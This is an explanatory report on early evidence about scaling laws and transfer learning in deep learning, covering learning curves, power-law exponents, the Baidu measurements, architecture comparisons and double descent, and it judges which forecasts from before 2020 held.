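# Transfer learning and scaling in deep learning before 2020: the early evidence and which forecasts held

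## Deep learning before 2020 and the terms of the debate

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple computing units. They learn from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. Most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks by the late 1990s. Interest revived from about 2006 and became widespread after 2012, when a neural network won ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising photographs, by a wide margin. Over the next seven years researchers built much larger networks, tried them on speech, translation and games, and disagreed about how much the approach could achieve. Some of them made forecasts with figures or dates, which are the easiest to check today.

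### A network that sorts photographs

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of the field for *Nature*, explain the method with a program that sorts photographs into houses, cars, people and pets. Its builders first collect a large set of photographs, called the training set, and label each one with its category. The network passes a photograph's pixel values through its layers and produces a score for each category. Before training, the scores are close to arbitrary.

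Training adjusts numbers inside the network called parameters, which LeCun and colleagues liken to knobs. A model's size is its number of parameters. The training procedure takes a small batch of photographs, measures how far the network's scores are from the right answers, and works out whether increasing each parameter slightly would raise or lower the error. It then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error and repeats with the next batch. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, describes the network behind the 2012 result, which had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million photographs.

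Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A larger network usually needs more operations for each photograph, and a larger training set has more photographs, so compute tends to rise with both.

A network with enough parameters can get nearly every training photograph right by memorising it, but this does not help with new photographs. The builders therefore keep some labelled photographs out of training (the test set) and count the finished network's mistakes on them. This estimates the generalization error, which is how often, or how badly, a trained model errs on examples it did not train on. The estimate relies on the standard assumption, explained in the *Generalization* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases. If the builders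 train and test on holiday snapshots and users then send in stills from security cameras, the true error may be much higher than the estimate.

### Learning curves and power laws

The builders could train the sorter from scratch on 1,000 photographs, then 10,000, then 100,000, and measure the generalization error each time. A plot of that error against the amount of training data is a learning curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, add that the curve should show the average error over many possible training sets of each size, since any single set may be a lucky or unlucky draw.

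The term "learning curve" often causes confusion because many people who work with neural networks use it for a plot of one network's error during training, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, also treats the curve for the number of examples and the curve for the number of training steps as separate curves with the same name. Only the plot of error against the amount of training data is relevant to whether a bigger collection of photographs would help.

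A short formula describes many learning curves fairly well. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used it for networks of a fixed size:

error = a·m^(−b) + c

- *error* is the generalization error, for instance the fraction of new photographs that the network puts in the wrong category.
- *m* is the number of training examples.
- *a* is a positive constant that sets the height of the curve.
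- *b* is the scaling exponent, which sets how steeply error falls. Some papers write it as a negative number; with the minus sign in the formula, b is positive, and a larger b means that error falls faster.
- *c* is the error that remains however large m becomes.

The term a·m^(−b) is a power law: multiplying m by a fixed factor always multiplies the term by a fixed factor. Some invented values for the photograph sorter, a = 3.18, b = 0.3 and c = 0.05, give these errors:

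| Training photographs (m) | a·m^(−b) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Every tenfold increase in photographs halves the part of the error that more data can remove and leaves the 5% floor unchanged. The amount of data needed for each halving depends heavily on b, rising from ten times as much at b = 0.3 to about 20,000 times as much at b = 0.07. Subtracting the floor, c, from the error and plotting the result on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with a downward slope of b. A straight line is easy to extend, which is much of the reason power laws are suited to forecasting.

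The formula fails for very small training sets. With fewer than about 150 photographs, the invented values give an error above 75%, which is worse than guessing at random among four equally common categories.

The constant c includes irreducible error, which remains however much data or model size the builders add. For example, a photograph may be too blurred for anyone to make out, or its label may be wrong. When the size of the network is fixed, c also includes mistakes that a larger network would avoid. Hestness and colleagues interpreted the constant in their fixed-size fits as the point where a network has run out of capacity. A learning curve that flattens may therefore only mean that the network is too small, so researchers also fit formulas that include model size or compute along with data. A fitted formula that gives a model's error from any of these quantities is called a scaling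 law.

Novikov offers an explanation for why error follows a power law, based more on how often different situations occur in the world than on the network. In his model, a learner gradually masters a set of situations, and its error is the chance that the next situation is one it has not mastered. If all situations are equally common, error falls exponentially. If a few are common and many are rare, with frequencies that follow a power law, error follows a power law too. For the photograph sorter, a dog seen from the front turns up constantly, while a dog half hidden under a blanket might turn up once in many thousands of pictures. The model is a partial account at best because, as Novikov acknowledges, it leaves out generalization, and neural networks correctly classify many pictures unlike any they trained on.

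Learning curves do not always follow a power law. Viering and Loog reviewed the literature and concluded that no single formula fits all of them, and they collected cases in which more training data made a model worse. Extending a fitted line beyond the measured range assumes that the same trend continues there.

### Transfer from one task to another

Medical scans are more expensive to label than photographs of houses and pets because a doctor has to do the labelling. A hospital with only a few hundred labelled scans might therefore start from a network that already sorts ordinary photographs. Using what a model learned on one task or dataset to do better on another is called transfer learning. The first round of training, on the large general dataset, is called pretraining.

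The hospital can reuse the network in two basic ways. The first is to leave the pretrained parameters unchanged, run each scan through the network, and train a simple classifier to predict diagnoses from the outputs of an inner layer, which are called fixed features. The second, called fine-tuning, is to replace the last layer, which used to produce scores for houses and cars, and continue training the network on the scans, so that the pretrained parameters also change. By 2019, fine-tuning the entire network was the more popular choice, according to *Transfusion* (2019), a paper on medical imaging.

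*Multi-task pre-training of deep neural networks for digital pathology* (2020) describes a drawback of each method. A simple classifier on fixed features trains quickly and is less prone to memorising a small dataset, but the features may suit everyday photographs better than tissue samples. Fine-tuning can adapt the features to the new task, but adjusting millions of parameters with only a few hundred scans risks overfitting. Earlier training can also make a model perform worse on the new task than it would have without that training, which is called negative transfer.

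Networks can be pretrained without human labels through self-supervised learning, in which the targets come from the data itself. For example, a network can be trained to fill in a hidden patch of a photograph or guess a hidden word in a sentence. This greatly enlarges the supply of possible training data, because labels cost money while unlabelled text and pictures are abundant. Before 2018, it was far from obvious that the idea would matter much. LeCun and colleagues, who favoured learning without labels, reported in 2015 that an earlier form of unlabelled pretraining was necessary only for small datasets.

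### Specialised systems and general architectures

Before 2012, a system for sorting photographs was typically domain-specific, meaning that people designed its features, rules or stages for a single kind of problem. Engineers who knew about images wrote procedures to extract edges, textures or shapes from the pixels, and a fairly simple classifier learned to work with the results. Good procedures were hard to write because they had to ignore large differences between pictures of the same thing and still detect small differences between pictures of different things. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two pictures of Samoyeds in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel, while pictures of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may be nearly identical.

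A general architecture is a network design that people use with little change across many kinds of problem, leaving the features for training to find. Three families of design recur in the debates of the period:

- Convolutional networks apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, so that a detector for an ear works wherever the ear happens to be.
- Recurrent networks read a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time and carry forward an internal summary of what came before. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with added controls over what the summary keeps and what it drops.
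- Transformers, which date from 2017, process all elements of a sequence together and compute for each one how much to draw on each of the others.

The difference between specialised and general methods is one of degree. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions that nearby pixels in an image belong together and that the same pattern can appear anywhere. Krizhevsky and his co-authors counted this as an advantage because it leaves fewer parameters to learn. People who credit general methods for the success in image recognition may therefore be describing the same network as people who credit a well-chosen piece of human knowledge.

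### Three disputed questions

The disputes of 2012 to 2019 come down to three questions, which are easy to run together.

Everyone expected more photographs and larger networks to help somewhat, but people disagreed about how long error would keep falling with scale and how much that would cost. Two people who accepted the same power law could still draw opposite conclusions if one focused on the repeated halving of error and the other on the tenfold increase in cost each halving required. Progress might stop because error had reached its irreducible floor, or because data, money or hardware had run out while error was still falling.

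A good learning curve on one task does not show that the learning will carry over to others. An image classifier can become excellent at recognizing houses and pets and remain useless for X-rays. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, later found no simple universal law for transfer between arbitrary tasks, although results on one task predicted results on another reasonably well when the two were similar. Researchers also disagreed about how pretraining helps. It might lower the final error, or it might only get the network to the same error sooner. In 2020, *Learn Faster and Forget Slower via Fast and Stable Task Adaptation* still described this as an open debate.

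*Would general architectures displace specialised ones?* For displacement, a general design has to outperform the specialised one, and people then have to stop building the specialised one. Steadily falling error in general systems would not be enough, because specialised systems could improve too and stay ahead. Displacement could also happen without any transfer learning, if a single network design took over in every field but each field still trained its own network from scratch.

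### Kinds of forecast and how to judge them

People answered these questions in different forms, and evidence that would sink one form of forecast may leave another untouched.

A numerical projection extends a measured trend to a value nobody has measured yet. Someone who had only the results up to 100,000 photographs in the table above might project an error of 10% at a million. If the error measured at a million differs from 10% by clearly more than the uncertainty of the fit, that counts against the projection. Such projections are usually conditional. They give the error that would follow if somebody collected the photographs, without predicting that anybody will, and they remain untested if nobody does.

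A dated probability gives the chance that an event will happen by a deadline, for example 70% that by the end of 2018 a network will sort photographs more accurately than people do. One outcome can hardly refute this forecast, because the forecaster allowed a 30% chance that the event would not happen. Judging someone's probabilities therefore requires a set of forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

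Claims about a direction or a limit contain no figure and usually no date. Krizhevsky and his co-authors give an example of each in a prologue they added when their paper was reissued in 2017. They write that most computer vision researchers had assumed that merely showing a network labelled pictures would never solve the problem of classifying objects in natural images, which is a claim about a limit. Their own view, that learning beats programming on complicated tasks given enough data and computation, is a claim about a direction. The first example is the winners' recollection of what their opponents thought, so it is weaker evidence than something the opponents published at the time. One clear success refutes a claim that something will never work, but years of failure cannot prove it. A claim about a direction can survive a bad year or two, but a sustained movement the other way counts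 against it. The wording of both kinds matters because terms like "solve" and "enough data" leave a good deal of room for argument afterwards.

This report gives each forecast one of four verdicts, as of October 2026. A forecast is *confirmed* if what it described happened, by the deadline if it had one. It is *confirmed late* if the event happened after the predicted date. It is *refuted* if the evidence contradicts it or if its deadline has passed without the event. A verdict based on a missed deadline is provisional, and changes to confirmed late if the event happens later. A forecast is *undecided* if its deadline is still ahead, if nobody has met its conditions, or if the evidence is too mixed or the wording too vague to settle it. For a dated probability, the verdict applies only to the event, and the Brier score measures the quality of the probability.

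## How error falls as training data grows

Around 1990, theorists mostly predicted that error would fall as a power law in the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. When researchers later measured deep networks on real tasks, they also found power laws, but the exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5 and about 20,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.07.

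### The theory of around 1990

To estimate a coin's chance of landing heads, one can toss it m times and take the share of heads. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so four times as many tosses halve it. Hestness and colleagues derive this rate, an exponent of 0.5, for a fair coin in an appendix to their 2017 paper.

An exponent of 1 can arise when a perfect rule exists and the learner only has to locate it. Suppose brightness alone separates daytime photographs from night-time ones, with a sharp cut-off. After the learner trains on m labelled photographs, the cut-off must lie between the brightest night photograph and the darkest day photograph among them. That gap shrinks in proportion to 1/m on average, and the learner can misclassify only new photographs whose brightness falls inside it.

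Theorists reached more general results in two ways. Some proved upper limits on the error using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. Their proofs needed strong assumptions, such as that some model in the class makes no mistakes. Hestness and colleagues considered such assumptions too strict for most real applications and the resulting limits too loose to be useful. Others used methods from statistical physics to calculate the expected error of particular models. Shun-ichi Amari and his co-workers obtained exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2 in this way, depending on their assumptions about the problem.

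None of these exponents could hold for all data. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) cite a proof that, for any learning method, the error on some source of data approaches its lowest possible value arbitrarily slowly. Researchers therefore had to measure the exponent for photographs or speech.

### Forecasts from small training runs

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, used the power law to save computer time at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They had many candidate classifiers for handwritten digits, and training just one on the full database could take weeks. They wanted to predict from small training runs which candidates were worth training in full.

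Their method uses the training error, meaning the error on the examples the classifier trained on, as well as the test error. With few examples, a classifier fits its training set too well and does badly on new cases. As the training set grows, the training error rises and the test error falls until they meet. In the notation of the earlier formula, Cortes and colleagues assumed that the two errors approach the common value c symmetrically:

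test error = c + a·m^(−b)

training error = c − a·m^(−b)

Adding the two equations gives 2c, which does not depend on m. Subtracting them gives 2a·m^(−b), which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The sum therefore gives an estimate of the final error long before the classifier reaches it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier trained on 1,000 digits has a test error of 12% and a training error of 4%. With 4,000 digits, the errors are 10% and 6%. The two errors add up to 16% both times, so the final error should be 8%. The difference between them fell from 8% to 4% when the data quadrupled, so the exponent is 0.5. At 16,000 digits the difference should be 2%, which puts the test error at 9%.

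Cortes and colleagues first tried this on a simple classifier that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Using runs on up to 2,560 examples, they closely predicted its errors at up to 15,360 examples. They then tested a modified version of LeNet, an early convolutional network. From three smaller runs, they predicted that its test error after training on the full database of 60,000 digits would be less than half that of the original LeNet. The full training run took three weeks, and the measured error was close to the prediction. As a numerical projection, this is *confirmed*, although it covers one network and extrapolates to only several times as much data.

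Cortes and colleagues fitted exponents that agreed with the theoretical range of 0.5 to 1. They also noticed that harder tasks, those with a higher final error, tended to have smaller exponents. No theory they knew of explained this.

The method does not directly apply to the large networks of the 2010s. A network that can memorise its training set has near-zero training error at every size of that set, so the sum of training and test error keeps falling and no longer indicates where the test error will end up.

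### A billion words and 300 million images

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) grew out of an effort to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. Banko and Brill considered better algorithms and more sophisticated features, but first tested existing methods on far more text. The task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal". Nobody had to label the examples by hand because any well-edited text already contains the right word.

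Banko and Brill collected a billion words of text for training programs to choose between easily confused words, about a thousand times as much as anyone had used for this task. They trained four simple learning methods on increasingly large portions of the text and tested them on newspaper text from a source excluded from training. Average accuracy across ten sets of confusable words was still rising at a billion words. They described the curves as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in text added roughly the same number of percentage points.

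As the training data grew from one million to one billion labelled words, their accuracy rose from 96.2% to 98.8% for "then" and "than", and from 81.8% to 90.2% for "among" and "between". If the error follows a power law with no floor, these endpoints imply exponents of about 0.17 and 0.09. Two points are too few to estimate an exponent reliably, but both values are far below 0.5. None of the four methods was a deep network, so such slow improvement is not unique to deep learning.

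Computer vision networks grew much deeper between 2012 and 2017, but most researchers still pretrained them on the same million or so ImageNet photographs. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used an internal Google collection of 300 million images. Software had labelled the images automatically, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The researchers pretrained the same 101-layer network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set. They then used each pretrained network as the starting point for other tasks, including object detection, which means finding the objects in a picture and drawing boxes around them.

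Performance rose with each increase in pretraining data, and Sun and colleagues concluded that it grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. In the main comparison on object detection, the network pretrained on all 300 million images scored 36.7 out of 100, compared with 34.3 for one pretrained on ImageNet. An earlier group had seen detection scores level off at 100 million images, which Sun and colleagues attributed mainly to that group's smaller networks and partly to its noisier, less varied data.

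The network went through each subset four times, so it trained ten times as long on 300 million images as on 30 million. The shorter runs were probably too short, since a random 30 million images gave a detection score of 31.9, while Sun and colleagues got 34.5 on the same test after about 150 passes through 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Some of the improvement with more data is therefore likely due to longer training. But Sun and colleagues thought their figures understated the benefit of data, because they had little chance to tune the training for 300 million images when one run took two months on 50 graphics processors.

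Over a short range, a logarithmic rise in accuracy is almost impossible to tell apart from a power-law fall in error, though Hestness and colleagues called the logarithmic conclusion curious. Suppose that error falls from 70% to 60% between 10 million and 1 billion images. At 100 million, halfway along the logarithmic axis, the logarithmic formula gives an error of 65.0% and the power law gives 64.8%. No experiment with four dataset sizes could separate them. At much larger dataset sizes, the two differ greatly. The logarithmic rise cannot continue indefinitely, because it would eventually take accuracy past 100%. Google's announcement, *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, left open whether models would keep improving meaningfully beyond a billion images.

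### How the Baidu group measured learning curves

Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, set out to measure learning curves in several fields with one procedure. They covered translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character of a text), image classification and speech recognition. Their measurements took roughly 50 years of time on graphics processors, spread over many machines. For each task they worked as follows:

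1. They chose a leading network design and a dataset large enough that a hundredth or a thousandth of it would still be useful for experiments.
2. They shuffled the dataset and cut it into training sets, which they called shards, each about twice the size of the one before: 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on. They scored every network on the same set of held-out examples.
3. They removed most of the techniques that restrain a network from memorising, so that its capacity would depend on its size.
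4. On the smallest shard they trained many versions of the design, with different numbers of layers and units, and kept the one with the lowest error on the held-out examples.
5. They moved up shard by shard. At each step they guessed a suitable model size from the step before and searched around it, usually trying different training settings as well.
6. They plotted the lowest error for each shard against the shard's size and fitted a power law to the part of the curve that looked straight on logarithmic axes.

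The search in steps 4 and 5 greatly changes the measured curve. In translation, Hestness and colleagues also trained two networks of fixed size on all the shards. The error of these networks fell towards a constant, with exponents of 0.360 and 0.300. When they picked the best size for each shard, the power law held over a longer range but was much shallower, with an exponent of 0.128. The steeper exponents describe only the part of the error above the constant, while 0.128 describes the whole error.

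The table below lists the exponents, b, fitted for the best networks. The last column shows the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error, calculated as 2^(1/b) and ignoring irreducible error.

| Task | Error measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | Share of word pieces wrong | 0.128 | About 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | About 39,000 times |
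| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | About 1,600 times |
| ImageNet classification | Share of top guesses wrong | 0.309 | About 9.4 times |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 | About 10 times |

Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the word or character that came next. It is zero only if the model is always certain and always right. Halving it for the word models would take about 39,000 times as much data, calculated from the less rounded exponent of 0.0656. The largest shard for these models held about 400 million words, so they would have needed roughly 16 trillion. Even that may be too low, because nobody can predict every next word, so part of the cross-entropy is irreducible.

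The exponents also depend on how one counts mistakes. The same image classifiers had an exponent of 0.309 when only the top guess counted and 0.488 when any of the top five guesses could be right. Halving the error takes 9.4 times as many photographs by the first measure and about four times as many by the second, which is close to the old theoretical value. Comparing exponents between fields, such as speech and translation, therefore partly compares their error measures.

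### The three regions of the curve

Hestness and colleagues describe a learning curve with three regions. In the small-data region, a network does no better than guessing. Their ImageNet classifiers stayed in this region when trained on fewer than about 25 photographs for each of the 1,000 categories. In the power-law region, each doubling of the data cuts the error by about 19% if the exponent is 0.309, but by less than 5% if it is 0.0656. In the last region, the curve flattens as it nears the irreducible error.

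They saw the last region only in toy problems, not on any real task. The error of small networks did level off, but for lack of capacity. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million parameters at about 860 hours.

Errors on the largest shards tended to lie above the straight line. Hestness and colleagues responded by searching harder for good training settings, which usually closed much of the gap. They attributed the gap to the difficulty of training big networks on big datasets, which is plausible. But they looked hardest for improvements at the points that missed the line, so the curves are straight partly because of where they spent their effort.

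### Whether a better architecture steepens the curve

Hestness and colleagues found that a better architecture lowers the whole error curve without making it steeper, and they inferred that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets. The inference follows if the finding is right, because parallel curves stay in the same order as the dataset grows.

Their evidence came from comparing models built for the same task. Two speech recognisers with quite different architectures had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296. For character models, changing the optimiser lowered the error by about 5% and left the exponent nearly unchanged. For word prediction, two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and a recurrent highway network produced nearly parallel curves.

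Small differences in steepness could easily have gone unnoticed. The main text gives practically the same exponent for all the word models, but an appendix lists 0.066 for the LSTMs and 0.070 for the recurrent highway network. Over the experiment's 400-fold range of data, that difference changes the cross-entropy by about 2%. If these trends continued, halving the error would take about 36,000 times as much data for the LSTMs and 20,000 times as much for the recurrent highway network. The comparison was also narrow, since the word models were all recurrent and the image classifiers were all of one type.

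*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made a wider comparison, training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same text. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as the transformers did. They fell behind further into the passage because they gained little from words more than about 100 places back, while the transformers kept improving. As the models grew, the transformers' error also fell faster than the LSTMs'.

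Kaplan and colleagues varied model size here, while the Baidu finding is about the amount of data. The two are connected because the Baidu group chose a new model size for each shard, and larger shards needed larger models. An architecture that gains less from extra parameters will therefore fall behind on larger shards. The Baidu group may have missed this effect because they used the Billion Word dataset for language modelling. It consists of separate sentences in shuffled order, so a network that could use information from earlier sentences had no advantage.

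### Recent explanations of the exponent

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer an explanation of why data and architecture should both matter. In their account, more text helps a model mainly by letting it use words from further back. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and derive the exponent in three steps:

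- Tokens that are further apart are less strongly correlated. The correlation falls as n^(−β), where n is the distance between them. A model trained on P tokens can pick up a correlation only if it stands out from the random noise in the sample, which shrinks as P^(−1/2). Setting the two equal gives the longest usable distance, which grows as P^(1/(2β)).
- A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining unpredictability approaches its limit as n^(−γ).
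- Putting the longest usable distance into the second relation makes the reducible error fall as P^(−γ/(2β)), so the exponent is γ/(2β).

Both β and γ are properties of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured β by counting tokens. They estimated γ from the predictions of trained models, and different kinds of model gave consistent values. For TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, they found γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, they found γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141. They then trained transformers on increasing amounts of each text, and the measured error curves matched the predicted ones over most of the range. At these exponents, halving the reducible error would take about 42 times as much data for the stories and about 136 times as much for the articles.

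The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this holds for the transformers they tested, but they expect it to fail for shallow networks and methods with fixed features, which should have much worse exponents. They also mention artificial data on which convolutional networks do better than transformers. If the theory is right, an LSTM that makes little use of words more than 100 places back would stop benefiting from more data once the usable distance passed that point. But their experiments covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the theory holds for the far larger training sets of current commercial models.

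Liu and Gore (2026) come closer to the Baidu finding in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that the exponent for current language models is about one third almost regardless of the text or the details of the architecture, which mainly affect the height of the curve. They attribute this exponent to softmax, the last step in a language model, which turns scores into probabilities. As the probabilities become sharply peaked, training makes smaller corrections to the parameters, and they calculate that the error then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. If every step uses new text, the same relationship holds for the amount of data.

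Liu and Gore's evidence includes Chinchilla, a family of language models from 2022. The original fit to the Chinchilla results gave a data exponent of 0.28, and a replication gave 0.37. One third lies between these values, but the measurements are too imprecise to single it out. Halving the reducible error would take 12 times as much data with an exponent of 0.28 and 6.5 times as much with 0.37. They present their idea as a hypothesis that needs more work.

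Irreducible error may explain much of the gap between an exponent of about one third and the 0.066 for the Baidu word models, because the Chinchilla fits subtract it and the Baidu fits do not. If the reducible part of the error falls with an exponent of 0.28 but makes up only a quarter of the total, the total falls with an exponent of about 0.07 at that point. Liu and Gore also describe models that see new text at every step, while Cagnetta and colleagues study models limited only by the amount of data. The two theories may therefore partly describe different situations, although they disagree about whether the kind of text matters.

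Other work from 2026 does not settle that disagreement. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the exponent from the same idea as Novikov's model, that the remaining error comes from rare cases. If the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−α), then m examples cover roughly the m^(1/α) most common patterns, and the total frequency of the rest shrinks as m^(−(α−1)/α). For α = 1.5, the predicted exponent is 0.333 and the measured value was 0.340. Across five values of α, the average discrepancy was about 0.015. In those experiments the data alone set the exponent. However, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports power-law learning curves for random walks on networks of points, which have no power-law correlations. A power law in the data is therefore one possible cause of a power law in the error, but not the only one. *Statistical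 Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds two further influences, which are how the researchers preprocess the data and whether the network learns new features during training or mostly relies on the ones it started with.

The Baidu finding is *refuted* as a general rule, mainly by the comparison between LSTMs and transformers, though that evidence is indirect. It has held up well for smaller changes to the architecture. Cagnetta and colleagues obtained compatible exponents from several transformer variants, and Liu and Gore expect such variants to differ only in the height of the curve.

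### Choosing the data

Hestness and colleagues had found nothing that changed the power-law exponent within a field. To beat the power law, a model would have to learn more from each additional example, and they thought this might be difficult without changing the dataset. They recommended studying techniques such as data filtering.

Banko and Brill had already tried something similar, training ten classifiers on different random samples of the same million labelled words and running them on unlabelled text. They chose half of the next examples to label from those on which the classifiers disagreed most, and the other half at random, because a set of only disputed examples contained too many difficult ones. For the same number of labels, this gave higher accuracy than labelling text in the order it came, and accuracy rose with the size of the pool they could choose from.

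In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) ranked training examples by difficulty and discarded some of them. Their theory implied keeping the hard examples when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it is scarce. With a good ranking, the error of image classifiers fell faster than a power law as the number of retained examples grew, both in the theory and in experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues cite the work as an example of curation leading to better than power-law scaling.

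The suggestion that selecting data could beat the power law is therefore *confirmed*, though the curves in the 2022 work count only the examples that the researchers kept from a larger collection. Selection saves training time, and it can save labelling if the ranking does not need labels, but somebody still has to gather the larger collection.

### Comparing architectures on small datasets

In the ideal case, where the curves are parallel, the architecture with the lower error on 1% of the data also has the lower error on all of it, by the same ratio. Hestness and colleagues hoped that this would let researchers search for better designs with much less computation, provided the small dataset was large enough to put the networks in the power-law region. They warned that a badly tuned network may still do no better than chance on a dataset from which a well-tuned one has begun to learn. They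 left it to later work to find out how to tell when a dataset is large enough.

Earlier researchers had reasons to doubt that comparisons on small training sets would hold on larger ones. Cortes and colleagues opened their 1993 paper with a sketch of three classifiers whose curves cross, so that the best one at 10,000 examples is no longer the best beyond 15,000. Banko and Brill found a similar change in real data. Letting three of their learners vote beat the best single learner on small amounts of text, made little difference beyond a million words, and lowered accuracy on the largest training sets. They advised the field to put less weight on comparisons that used only small training sets.

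The 2017 image experiments give similar but less clear evidence. Sun and colleagues found that moving from ImageNet to 300 million images raised the detection score by 3 points for a 152-layer network but by only 1.87 points for a 50-layer one. A test on ImageNet alone would have understated the deeper network's advantage. But the two networks differ more in size than in design, and the Baidu procedure was meant to handle such differences by letting each design grow with the data. The comparison between LSTMs and transformers is more troubling because the gap between the designs themselves widened with scale. A small trial might have correctly favored the transformer but made its advantage look minor.

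The claim about small datasets is *undecided* because its condition, that the small dataset be large enough, is too loose to test. Anyone who finds two curves that cross can conclude that the dataset was too small. A ranking from a single small dataset is clearly unreliable. Trials at several sizes are safer because they show whether the gap between two designs is growing or shrinking. The LeNet forecast of 1993 used three sizes.

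## How model size, data and computation combine

The Baidu group chose a new network size for every dataset, so their learning curves don't show what happens when only the network grows. Statistics textbooks of the time predicted that as a model grew, its generalization error, or error on new cases, would fall to a minimum and then rise, in a U-shaped curve. In this account, a model with too few parameters misses real patterns in its training examples, while one with too many also fits accidents, such as wrongly labelled photographs, and so makes more errors on new cases. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a textbook's warning that a model with no training error is overfit and will typically do badly on new data, a view they describe as still widely accepted.

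### Networks that can memorise anything

Many successful networks were far too large by this standard. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 had about 50 parameters per training photograph. One possible defence was that real photographs and the usual training procedure somehow kept such networks from using their full capacity to memorise.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this with CIFAR10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They replaced every label with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. These are the figures for a network with about 1.65 million parameters:

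| Labels | Restraints on memorising | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Random cropping, weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |

Random cropping varies the photographs from one pass to the next, and weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero. When the labels were random, the network memorised all 50,000 of them but did no better than chance on new photographs. Training took only moderately longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million random labels.

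The same network, trained in the same way, can thus do well or be useless on new photographs depending on the labels, so its size cannot explain the difference. The restraints cannot explain much of it either, since removing them lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the narrower conclusion that guarantees based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, and that useful ones must also account for the data or the particular solution that training finds. Researchers still debate why a perfect fit does so little harm, which is the central puzzle of *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026).

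### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues extended the textbook U-shaped curve of error against model size to larger models. In one experiment, they fitted models of increasing size to 10,000 handwritten digits. The error on new digits fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 adjustable coefficients, just enough to fit every training digit exactly. Beyond this interpolation threshold, the error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum, a pattern they called double descent. A small neural network trained on 4,000 digits showed much the same pattern. It had to match ten output scores for each digit, or 40,000 values in total, and its error peaked at about 40,000 parameters.

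One explanation for the second descent is the number of available solutions. At the threshold, there is almost no variety in the ways a model can fit the examples, and the fit is usually contorted. A larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and common training methods seem to produce smooth fits with small coefficients. In a demonstration with ten data points, a measure of the size of the coefficients dropped from about 695 to 159 when the number of features rose from 40 to 4,000.

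Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the pattern in modern convolutional networks and transformers. The peak was most pronounced when they deliberately gave some training images wrong labels. On CIFAR10 with correct labels, the error only levelled off for a while. They also found that the threshold depends on training time, because a network that trains longer can fit more examples. Error peaks when the number of training examples is close to the most the network can fit. Extra data can therefore do harm by moving the peak towards larger networks. Some of their transformers did worse with 18,000 translation examples than with 4,000.

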